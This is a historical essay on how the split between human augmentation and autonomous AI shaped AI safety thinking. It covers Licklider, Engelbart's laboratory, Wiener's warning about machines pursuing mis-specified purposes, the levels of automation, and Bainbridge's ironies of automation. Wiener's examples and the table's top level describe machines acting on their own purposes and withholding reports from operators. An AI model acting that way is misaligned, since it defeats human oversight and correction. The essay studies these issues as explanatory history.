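# How the split between augmenting people and building autonomous AI shaped thinking about AI safety

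## What augmentation, autonomous AI and alignment mean

Computing researchers have pursued both augmentation and autonomous AI since the early 1960s. Augmentation means designing machines, methods and training together so that people can understand and solve harder problems. Autonomous AI is built to carry out whole tasks without a person directing each step. An architect uses an augmentation system when sketching a building on a screen, checking the glare from its windows and moving a wall. A program that turns the client's brief into finished drawings is autonomous AI, at least for that job.

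Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend or value. It is a central problem of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from doing serious harm. People who work on alignment have mostly thought about agents, which are systems that choose and take actions in pursuit of a goal. Tool AI answers, predicts or proposes, and leaves the choice and the action to a person.

The founders' writings about their aims only loosely fit the simple story that connects these terms. The story is that computing split around 1960 into a camp that wanted to help people think and a camp that wanted machines to think for themselves, that the autonomous camp won the money and attention, and that safety researchers later inherited its picture of what AI is. This is a claim about causes, and it may be partly right.

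### Licklider's division of labour

In the spring and summer of 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He had looked for a time-and-motion study of technical thinking and found none, so he used himself as the subject. Licklider (1960) reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. At one point he wanted to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating comparable figures, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also found that he chose what to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

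Licklider admitted that a single diary was an inadequate sample, but he based a division of labour on it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into testable models, run the models against data, draw graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. It would also make simple evaluations of courses of action where the data allowed a formal statistical analysis.

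People would also keep the job closest to safety, which is dealing with very improbable situations when they arise. Each is rare, but there are so many of them that the chance of meeting one is often too large to neglect. Licklider noted that this was already among the human operator's most important functions. His paper appeared in a journal of human factors, the study of how people perform as parts of technical systems such as aircraft and power plants. Researchers in that field call it supervisory control when a machine does the work and a person monitors it and steps in.

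Licklider wanted a closer partnership than that. He disliked the large military systems in which operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" because they had been intended to be fully automatic and had fallen short. In a symbiosis, person and machine would work on the same problem at the same time, and the machine might suggest a course of action. Designers now use the term "mixed initiative" when either the person or the machine can start an action, and the machine decides when to act, ask or wait.

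Licklider thought people should set the goals and judge the results because they were better at it. He described people as flexible and slow, and computers as fast, accurate and single-minded, and he divided the work accordingly. People would supply the goals, he wrote, "at least in the early years". His argument rests on who is more competent at the time, not on any danger from machines, so it gets weaker as machines improve. Anyone who wants people to keep both jobs after machines have become good at them needs a different argument.

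His forecast has a similar limit. He expected the partnership to do intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone, and in 1960 nobody had much reason to ask how it would compare with a machine alone. Complementarity is a stricter standard because it requires a person and an AI together to do better than either does alone.

### Engelbart's system of person and tools

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, had a broader idea of what the help should include. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report to the US Air Force's research office, he defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and find solutions. A machine that delivered correct solutions nobody understood would meet only part of this definition.

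In Engelbart's view, culture has already extended everyone's abilities by four means: artifacts (physical objects, from pencils to computers), language (the concepts and symbols a person thinks in), methodology (the procedures and strategies for organising work) and training in the use of the other three. He called the human together with these four means the H-LAM/T system, after their initials, and proposed to improve this system. A new computer matters only through the processes in which somebody uses it, so a person who gets the machine but keeps the old methods may gain very little.

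People can understand or act only in small steps, yet they solve problems far larger than any one step. Engelbart explained this with what he called process hierarchies. Every process consists of smaller processes, which are themselves made up of smaller ones, and a good method arranges them so that a person can work through a large problem step by step. His example was writing an important memo, which takes planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. If the memo is a paragraph long, the writer may do the first three tasks mentally. A complicated memo needs paper, successive drafts and revised plans at every stage. An executive process selects what to do next and supervises the rest, and Engelbart thought that the methodology of the whole system lay in this executive process.

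Because processes nest in this way, a change to one affects others. Engelbart imagined a writing machine with a stylus that could copy any line from an earlier draft. It would save typing and also let a writer put down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards. This would leave room for more complex trains of thought, which would in turn make new ways of keeping files useful. He concluded that a research group should pursue the quickest gains first, then use its improved tools and methods to build the next improvement. This strategy is called bootstrapping. He wanted to begin with tools for computer programmers, and his own laboratory tried the strategy for more than a decade.

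Engelbart wrote the 1962 report because he thought the world's problems were growing more complex faster than people's ability to cope with them, not because of dangerous machines. The report's connection to AI safety comes from its hierarchy. If a large problem breaks into steps that a person can take, then perhaps a person can also check a large piece of work step by step, including work done by a machine. Alignment researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot check unaided. One approach, amplification, combines a person with AI assistants so that together they can answer or judge what the person could not alone.

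Engelbart used a similar phrase, "intelligence amplification", which he traced to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. He meant that a trained person with the tools exhibits more intelligence than the unaided person could. The shared word does not prove that one idea came from the other, but both assume that a hard piece of thinking can be broken into small pieces without losing what made it hard. Engelbart illustrated this assumption but did not prove it. He conceded that no existing theory could evaluate the performance of a system made up of a person and tools, and that progress would need experiments.

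### The Dartmouth proposal and the name "artificial intelligence"

The founding text of autonomous AI is older than either of these. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for support for ten men to study the subject for two months. They wanted to learn how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and "improve themselves". They wrote down that last aim ten years before the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. They allowed that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that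 people did not know how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

In Licklider's and Engelbart's plans, the person is part of the working system, and the goal is to extend what that person can do. The Dartmouth plan instead has people write the program and focuses on the program's own abilities.

More than thirty years after inventing the name "artificial intelligence", McCarthy (1989) wrote in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* that he had done so partly to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He thought the cyberneticists' concentration on analog feedback was misguided. Their leading figure was Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and McCarthy wanted to avoid having either to accept him as a guru or to argue with him. Minsky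 told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced him either, because he disagreed with Wiener's ideas.

Nothing here suggests that McCarthy was rejecting an argument about safety. The recollection came late, it gives one reason among several, and the disagreement it describes is about whether to pursue intelligent machines through feedback devices or through programs. The name also dates from 1955, five years before Wiener's best-known warning. McCarthy did, however, distance the new field somewhat from Wiener, who would soon make an argument about safety.

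### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener gave his warning in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May. Automation was spreading fast. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital machines in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

Wiener's main evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was an IBM checkers program that reviewed the record of past games and changed the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener thought this refuted the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its maker has not put in. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but warned that this understanding may come too late, because a machine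 that works faster than people can follow may finish its task long before they understand how it did so.

To stop a machine, a person needs information as well as a switch. Wiener compared the person in charge to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. A factory owner who programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible may go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games would learn to win by the rules of the game. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" in a war the country did not survive. People now remember the lecture for Wiener's conclusion that if we use a machine so fast and irrevocable that we cannot interfere once it has started, we should make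 certain beforehand that the purpose we give it is "the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener demanded a correct purpose for cases in which people cannot intervene in time, so designers can approach the problem in two ways. They can try to get the purpose right before they start the machine, or they can try to keep the machine slow and intelligible enough for people to correct it. Interpretability research, which explains what happens inside a trained model in terms people can understand, supports the second approach. Augmentation might too, since a person who takes part in each step has more of the information needed to intervene, as long as that person can keep up with the machine. Wiener's reasoning also provides an argument that Licklider lacked for people to keep judging the results even when the machine is better at the task, because they are the ones who know, or can find out, what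 they wanted.

Newspapers gave a cruder version of the lecture. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer set. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or consider the human will an illusion.

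Samuel had a point against one part of the lecture. Wiener had compared machines to the clever Greek slaves of dull Roman masters, and had argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He had made similar arguments since at least 1949, when, in a text that Vice quotes, he called every degree of independence in a learning machine "a degree of possible defiance". Defiance does seem to need something like a will, but the bottle factory ruins its owner without one, by carrying out the only purpose it has, which he gave it. Samuel's own "subsidiary" intentions allow for the same problem, because a programmer can write every rule and still fail to foresee what the rules together will produce. His program could beat him with weightings that he had not chosen. The picture of rules laid down in advance is even harder to apply to present-day AI systems, because most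 of what they do comes from training on data.

He did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wrote of problems that people ought in justice to delegate to machines. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later worries an almost paranoid obsession, largely unjustified given how much good computers had done. This is a reasonable verdict on the computers of 1981, but it does not bear on the conditional, since people could generally switch those computers off before they did much harm. Wiener also sometimes located the danger in people rather than in a machine revolt. Asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that they might, and that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness" in people who do not work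 out what machines can and cannot do.

Alignment researchers have since adopted Wiener's sentence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes it in an essay for OpenMind to explain failures of value alignment, in which people give a machine objectives that do not quite match their own. He thinks this is far more likely to cause trouble than a machine spontaneously turning evil. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses the term "standard model" for building AI to optimise a fixed, known objective. He argues that this approach will become untenable in the real world because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly. The problem is still open enough that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a research area on defining a system's purpose.

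This early statement of the alignment problem came from cybernetics, not from the augmentation camp or the people who had just named artificial intelligence. Safety researchers trace their problem to a critic whom McCarthy preferred to avoid and whom Samuel contradicted in print, which suggests that they did not take their whole outlook from the builders of autonomous AI.

### A split with shared founders

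The two camps were never completely separate. Licklider saw no point in quarrelling with AI enthusiasts and conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He proposed symbiosis for the interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history.

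Licklider then helped fund research on the machines that were supposed to end the interim. In McCarthy's account, Licklider argued around 1960, as an adviser to the Air Force, that the military was building large command-and-control systems without supporting the basic science behind them. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, offered to set up and fund an office for that science if Licklider would head it, and he judged AI to be one of the relevant fields. McCarthy gave him substantial credit for ARPA's support of AI. McCarthy thought the field would have developed much more slowly in the United States if its founders had first had to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and engineers.

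The two sides shared terms as well as funding. Engelbart took "intelligence amplification" from Ashby. McCarthy counted Ashby, along with Wiener, among the thinkers who had missed the importance of programming. Engelbart also used the other side's term, remarking that the development of "artificial intelligence" had been going on for centuries. He meant that people had slowly built up tools, symbols and methods to help them think. His work and Licklider's became part of the background to human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers.

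The two camps had so much contact that an idea about safety could have passed from one to the other at many points over the next six decades. Whether any did, and whether the split stopped others, depends on what happened when the camps met. For each meeting, we need to know which idea about safety was at stake, whether alignment researchers adopted it, changed it or passed over it, and whether it holds up against the evidence gathered since, much of it from machines far more capable than any its originators had seen.

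## Engelbart's laboratory and McCarthy's laboratory, 1963 to 1977

ARPA began funding Engelbart's work at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) early in 1963. That year McCarthy moved to Stanford University, a few miles away, and set up the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Both men depended on the ARPA office that Licklider had just opened. By the end of 1977 Engelbart's group had broken up and SRI had sold its software to a company that rented out computer time. Stanford was still one of the country's main centres for AI. If the rise of autonomous AI pushed augmentation aside, there should be evidence of it in the records of these two laboratories.

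### Two laboratories with one sponsor

ARPA's computing office built up AI at Stanford much as it had at MIT and Carnegie Tech, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing. In 1965 the office raised Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five large team projects. DENDRAL, a program begun that year, worked out the likely structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements and came to rival expert chemists for some classes of compound. A later program, MYCIN, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. The MYCIN team also wrote TEIRESIAS, which showed users the basis of MYCIN's reasoning and made its store of knowledge easier to change.

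The Stanford laboratory worked on programs that assist people as well as machines that act alone. MYCIN gave advice to a doctor, which makes it tool AI. TEIRESIAS addressed how a person can follow the reasoning behind an answer, a problem close to Engelbart's own. The Stanford researchers still wanted to put expertise into a program, while Engelbart wanted to make a group of people more capable, and the program was only one of the things he meant to improve.

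Engelbart named his group the Augmentation Research Center (ARC) and funded it through several agencies. ARPA was the first to pay for building anything, and NASA and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center followed. In his later history of the laboratory, which Irby introduced in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Engelbart put the staff at about 18 in 1969 and 45 in 1976. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) gives about 30 for 1969. *A Lifetime Pursuit*, by Engelbart's daughter, Christina Engelbart, gives a peak of 47, and the Computer History Museum gives 50. The two laboratories' sizes are hard to compare because the National Research Council describes the growth of McCarthy's Stanford laboratory in projects, not people.

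Before he had a laboratory, Engelbart looked for common ground with AI researchers. In the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987), he recalled trying to interest Allen Newell, who with Herbert Simon had written some of the first AI programs. As he remembered it, Newell's group saw no reason to build special aids for people if machines were going to become smart enough. They disagreed about a forecast, and Engelbart's account does not mention the danger of smart machines.

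Otherwise relations seem to have been friendly. In 1966 SRI opened its own AI centre under Charles Rosen, whom Engelbart counted as a friend, and the centre later built a robot called Shakey. SRI therefore housed both kinds of research, and ARPA paid for both.

### How bootstrapping worked

A group can bootstrap only if it can use its current tool to build the next one, and Engelbart's project had no usable tool for its first year. Licklider required the project to run its programs on a very large computer in Santa Monica, which engineers there were converting to serve several users at once. The machine worked in that mode for a couple of hours a day and kept crashing. Meanwhile, SRI's managers thought Engelbart too unconventional to lead the project and replaced him. Licklider then offered less money for the following year. Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA, rescued the project with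 $80,000.

The group now had a small computer to itself. It cost more than $100,000, held 8,000 words of memory and stored everything on paper tape, so after a crash the staff had to reload both the program and the text. Engelbart chose text editing as the first application because it would help with the group's own reports, memos and software. The staff used the editor to write the documents and code for a better editor, and then repeated the process.

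This work grew into NLS, short for oN-Line System. By 1968 it could edit mixed text and graphics and hold a whole project's designs, documents and accounts. Programmers later kept their source code in it, with links to specifications, bug reports, change requests and the reasons for decisions. Project managers and support staff worked in it too. The mouse came out of a NASA-funded side project to compare devices for pointing at things on a screen. Engelbart sketched it, his colleague Bill English built it, and it did best in the tests.

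Engelbart expected new tools to change how people thought. In the Smithsonian's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994), he described a programmer who refused to work in outlines because he did not think that way. After a while, the programmer noticed how easily he could hide and rearrange parts of a program, and he was won over. This is weak evidence, since it is an inventor's anecdote about his own employee. IBM, as an outside evaluator for the Air Force, concluded that NLS "can contribute positively" to programmers' productivity and to the reliability of what they make. Engelbart (1978) cited the evaluation with approval in *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems*. The finding is encouraging, but it falls well short of the gains he had hoped for.

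On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed NLS to more than a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He ran it from the stage for ninety minutes, and colleagues in Menlo Park joined by television link and shared his screen. Charles Irby, who was in the audience, went to SRI the next week, refused to leave until Bill English came to talk to him, and ended up working there for seven years. Engelbart expected other laboratories to take up the work within a year. Visitors came and said "Wow", but then went back to what they had been doing. He compared them to people who had watched somebody levitate and found it interesting but irrelevant to their own future.

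The demonstration also hid a weakness in the system, which helped one person move through information but did little for people thinking together. David Evans, a student of Engelbart's, complained in his 1969 dissertation that NLS was a "highly developed monologue support system".

The Journal was the laboratory's system for storing and linking documents. Engelbart and Evans conceived it in 1966, the group began building it in 1969, and staff were using it regularly by 1970–71. The system stored each submitted document as a read-only file with a permanent catalogue number, so nobody could quietly revise it and any later document could link to it. Readers could search by number, author or title keyword, and could collect every passage on a given issue. Engelbart's group called the result "recorded dialog".

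Bardini and Friedewald count more than 30,000 Journal entries in five years. A staff member filed the *NLS Documents and Publications List* in November 1977 as number 42492. The list labels some items differently from the Journal, so the numbers may also have covered outside documents. Either way, it was a lot of writing for a few dozen people. Bardini and Friedewald think the Journal worked well for sharing information quickly and discussing half-formed ideas, but they are less sure it ever helped with planning, its original purpose.

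### How the laboratory came apart

Taylor had moved from NASA to ARPA, and in 1966 he told Engelbart about a plan to connect the agency's computers. At a meeting in April 1967, Engelbart volunteered his laboratory to run the Network Information Center, which would be the library and directory for the new network, the ARPANET. His staff were unhappy when he told them afterwards.

Engelbart then began to lose the people who had built NLS. Taylor left ARPA in 1969 and soon became a research manager at Xerox's new, well-funded Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). English and Jeff Rulifson, two of the system's main creators, moved there with several others in 1970 and 1971. According to the Computer History Museum, people joked bitterly that ARC was a training programme for PARC.

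The Network Information Center went online in late 1971 without any agreement on its purpose. Engelbart saw it as the next stage of bootstrapping, in which computing people across the country would come for information and then keep working together in NLS, but most of the network's users wanted a library. ARPA gave little guidance, and when Engelbart asked the other ARPA-funded laboratories what services they expected, he got vague and contradictory answers. In January 1972 Richard Watson, a senior member of the group, reported in a memo that people at a network meeting had treated ARC and its information centre as "somewhat of a joke".

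That same month Engelbart began to experiment on the laboratory itself. He divided the staff into four groups, balanced by age, sex, training and job, and made each group meet for at least two hours a week. The groups first discussed child-rearing, philosophies of life and hippies, and later discussed Engelbart. Staff complained that they had no clear roles or goals, that he went off alone to develop ideas, and that ARC was turning into a service operation. By July the chairman of the organising committee was writing that nobody knew what was going on. Gus Matzorkis, an outside consultant, found a "largely unacknowledged clash of personal values systems" and said that Engelbart dominated the group more than leaders do in most workplaces.

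Some of the staff then turned to Erhard Seminars Training, a commercial self-help course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. The Journal has very little about what followed, so Bardini and Friedewald rely on a fictionalised account by the computer scientist Jacques Vallée, which they interpret using the philosopher René Girard's theory of scapegoating. Vallée stood by his story when Bardini interviewed him, and former staff still had vivid memories of the episode twenty years later. The course probably did damage, but the scapegoat theory adds little because Matzorkis's report already explains most of the trouble.

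Sources give at least three dates for ARPA's withdrawal. Bardini and Friedewald say that it stopped its funding in 1974. Engelbart wrote in 1978 of twelve years of continuous funding from 1963, which would end in about 1975. In the history that Irby introduced, Engelbart says that ARPA and the Rome centre gave significant support until 1977, but that from 1974 the money went increasingly to applications specified by other organisations, and his own line of research "virtually stopped". Most likely, ARPA gave up on Engelbart's research programme in 1974 and went on buying services from his laboratory for up to three more years.

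Staff left ARC for PARC in two waves. Some of the system's main designers left in 1970 and 1971. The second wave began in the autumn of 1976, within weeks of SRI replacing Engelbart as director, which happened about six weeks after his house burned down. By Engelbart's count, about fourteen people ended up at PARC. ARC had kept hiring between the two waves, which is why Engelbart could place its peak in about 1974, while Bardini and Friedewald trace the start of its collapse to the experiments of 1972.

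In 1977, SRI sold the system to Tymshare, a Cupertino company that renamed it Augment. Christina Engelbart dates the transfer of the laboratory itself to 1978.

### Which explanations fit the records

Weak management is the best-supported explanation, because the staff wrote down their complaints at the time. Engelbart had concluded in the 1950s, while running a small company, that he was not a very effective manager. But some of what looks like bad management followed from bootstrapping. People who build tools for themselves quickly learn what people like themselves need, but learn much less about what others need. In October 1973 Watson wrote that ARC's managers had valued the information centre for what it could do for ARC's broader goals, and had often seen the network's needs "in NLS terms". Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the information centre, replied that the laboratory treated the centre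 as a "foster child".

NLS was also hard to learn. Many network users found its functions arcane and used simpler, faster programs to get the same information, and plain electronic mail programs left its mail system with no users outside ARC. Engelbart argued that if ease of use were all that mattered, everybody would still be riding tricycles. That was a reasonable argument for people who would use a system all day for years, but it would not persuade someone who just wanted to look something up.

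Personal computers arrived too late to be the main cause. ARPA had lost interest by 1974, and the Computer History Museum dates the long dominance of standalone machines from the late 1970s. But personal computers help explain why so few people tried to revive a shared system like NLS afterwards.

Bardini and Friedewald do not list competition from AI among their reasons for the collapse. Engelbart listed seven parties whose differing perceptions had contributed to it, including his own staff, SRI's managers and his sponsors, but he did not single out AI researchers. The staff he lost went to PARC, where they built computers for people to use.

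One fact does suggest that ARPA preferred AI. The agency began to demand more practical results after 1969, but the National Research Council found that ARPA's AI funding for Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon did not fall by much. AI's strongest centres came through a period that ARC did not survive. ARPA may instead have preferred large university departments that trained doctoral students. Rosen's group at SRI worked on AI and still suffered when ARPA moved money out of robotics after 1973, which supports this second explanation but hardly settles the matter.

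### Grudin's account of money and people

Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher who spent much of his career alongside AI groups, argues more broadly in *AI and HCI* (2009) that the two fields competed for the same money and talent. In his account, HCI languished when AI was in favour and thrived during "AI winters", when sponsors lost patience with AI.

Grudin's first example is a lull in about 1960. Managers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were looking for new uses for their huge computers and let a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, use them to create Sketchpad, which had the first graphical user interface. AI then boomed until the mid-1970s. Grudin's main figure for these years is the budget of MIT's Project MAC, which, in 2009 dollars, began at $14 million for 1963 and passed $20 million a year in the late 1960s. When governments cut back on AI in the mid-1970s, influential HCI laboratories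 formed at PARC, IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere.

AI recovered in the 1980s. Grudin puts annual spending on the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative at $400 million in 1988 (in 2009 dollars) and investment by 150 American companies at $2 billion in 1985. Another AI winter followed, and attendance at the main American AI conference fell from between 4,000 and 5,000 in the late 1980s to below 2,000 in 1991, while computer science departments hired HCI specialists.

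Some of these figures cover more than AI. The National Research Council puts Project MAC's annual budget at $2.3 million in the dollars of the time, roughly Grudin's figure before adjusting for inflation, and reports that only about a third of it went to AI. Project MAC was mainly about time-sharing, which let many people use one computer interactively. Engelbart's system depended on it too. The figure for 1988 has a similar problem. The National Research Council reports that Strategic Computing added $115 million to federal AI research that year, which is about $210 million in 2009 dollars, or half of Grudin's total. The programme also paid for faster computers.

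His best direct evidence comes from the early 1990s, when the National Science Foundation redirected much of its Human Interaction budget to AI topics. AI researchers who had lost their military funding also received much of a budget meant for collaboration systems. The two fields clearly competed for money, but this happened during an AI winter, when HCI should have gained.

The seesaw has a more basic problem in the 1960s and 1970s, because one ARPA office paid for both sides. Licklider and his immediate successors funded theorem proving and pattern recognition along with graphics and drawing tablets, and saw much of this work as a single field. Engelbart's and McCarthy's laboratories started in the same year and grew over the same period. Engelbart's laboratory, ARC, then lost its research money in 1974, just as Grudin's AI winter was beginning. The part of HCI that flourished during that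 winter, and that Grudin mostly writes about, tried to make widely available computers pleasant enough for individuals to choose them. Several former ARC staff benefited from its success. Grudin's account may hold for that field, but it does not explain what happened to Engelbart's, and he mentions Engelbart only in passing.

### Markoff's story of two camps

John Markoff, who covered Silicon Valley for *The New York Times*, tells this history as "AI versus IA" (intelligence augmentation). In his book *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), the two laboratories near Stanford represent opposed design philosophies, one aiming to replace people and the other to extend them. He also follows people who changed sides, such as Terry Winograd, who gave up AI research to design tools. The Computer History Museum similarly calls the difference an "early fork in the road".

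This is one journalist-historian's reading. It describes the founders' aims well, and Newell's reply to Engelbart fits it exactly, but it explains less well what became of the founders. PARC, the laboratory that took most from ARC, belongs on Markoff's augmentation side, and the Stanford AI Laboratory hardly appears in the records of ARC's decline.

### The methods and the record

PARC kept the mouse and many of NLS's basic ideas about working at a screen. After its own version of NLS failed, it dropped the links between documents and most of the emphasis on collaboration. Tymshare kept the software but cut the work on people and organisations, including a network of experienced users whom Engelbart had trained to try new ways of working and report back. It also kept him away from customers because it thought they would only ask for changes.

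So the buyers and imitators took the tools but left behind the idea of improving a group's methods and training along with them, since a mouse is much easier to copy than a way of working. Christina Engelbart writes that her father had expected something like this. He thought digital technology would advance faster than customs and skills, and that the imbalance would produce a trend towards automating people's work instead of augmenting it. If he was right, automation could have overtaken augmentation without any help from AI researchers, because machines are easier to improve than habits. ARC's own results suggest how hard it is to improve the way people work. Its methods improved when they were tied to a definite job, such as documenting software, but its attempt in 1972 to improve the group itself went badly.

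The Journal has the clearest connection to safety. Wiener's person at the switch would need this kind of permanent, linked record of who argued what, and why. ARC's record was candid. In November 1973 Donald Wallace, one of its programmers, filed a memo suggesting that Engelbart was deliberately keeping his staff confused and frustrated, like laboratory animals, in the hope of provoking a breakthrough. Bardini and Friedewald could cite it by number, 20039, almost thirty years later. But the Journal held only what people chose to put in it, and they mostly stopped writing during the Erhard seminars, when an outsider would most have wanted to know what was going on.

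## The aircraft cockpit and the study of people who supervise machines

Engelbart's laboratory kept its Journal so that people could follow one another's reasoning, while pilots and plant operators of the same period had to follow what a machine was doing. Autopilots and control computers did more of the work each year, but a person remained in charge and responsible for the result. Human factors psychologists and engineers studied what that person could do, and their findings are the longest record of people overseeing automated systems.

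### Ten levels of automation

In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Nobody could yet build a robot to do such work alone, so it was more practical to give the operator modest computer help and leave the planning to them. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Here they are for a vehicle that has found a leaking valve.

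| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided | The operator decides to close the valve and gives the order |
| 2 | Lists options | It offers closing the valve, clamping the pipe or surfacing |
| 3 | Lists options and suggests one | It offers all three and recommends closing the valve |
| 4 | Selects one action, which the person may or may not take | It proposes only closing the valve |
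| 5 | Selects an action and takes it if the person approves | It asks for permission and waits |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives the person time to stop it | It announces that it will close the valve in one minute |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports | It closes the valve and tells the operator |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | It closes the valve and answers questions |
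| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | It mentions the valve if it thinks the operator should know |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job and whether to report | The operator may never hear about the leak |

Tool AI stops at about level 4. The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most for safety, because it changes what happens when the operator isn't paying attention. If nobody responds, the valve stays open at level 5 but closes at level 6.

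The scale describes one decision at a time, but a real system can operate at several levels at once. An autopilot may hold an altitude without the pilot's approval while the pilot controls the descent. The scale also does not specify whether the person who approves an action at level 5 understands it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought that designers had misjudged what automation leaves for people to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that a designer who considers the operator unreliable tries to remove the operator, but still leaves the operator every task the designer cannot think how to automate. Licklider had complained about military systems of this kind. The leftover tasks tend to be the hard ones, and they nearly always include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

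Taking over requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a reliable system may have become a beginner again. By the time the operator takes over, something has probably already gone wrong. If the process then starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own last correction. Bainbridge concluded that this operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

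The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault fades in a similar way. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching does not replace that practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

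An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in seconds must decide with very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators write down readings to stay alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

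Bainbridge also argued that monitoring a computer's decisions would be "an impossible task" even for an operator who never got tired or forgot anything. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies its criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

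Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until the fault is beyond control. If a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. This answers Wiener's worry about machines that finish before anyone understands them, though Wiener did not mention the loss of efficiency. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

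Her paper argues from selected studies and does not measure how often these problems cause accidents, but it has lasted well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), Charles Billings, who worked on aviation safety at NASA, described two accidents that fit Bainbridge's account of people watching machines. The crews of a Northwest aircraft at Detroit and a Delta aircraft at Dallas apparently did not check before take-off that their aircraft were correctly set up, and an automatic device that should have warned them did not. Engineers had meant the device as a backup to the crew's own checks, but Billings suspected that after years of dependable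 service, crews had started to rely on such devices first.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called this kind of overreliance misuse. They called the opposite error, neglecting automation that could help, disuse, and named false alarms as a common cause. Their third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a job without considering how people will perform what is left of it. Bainbridge had raised the same problem of leftover tasks, and Parasuraman and Riley thought that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

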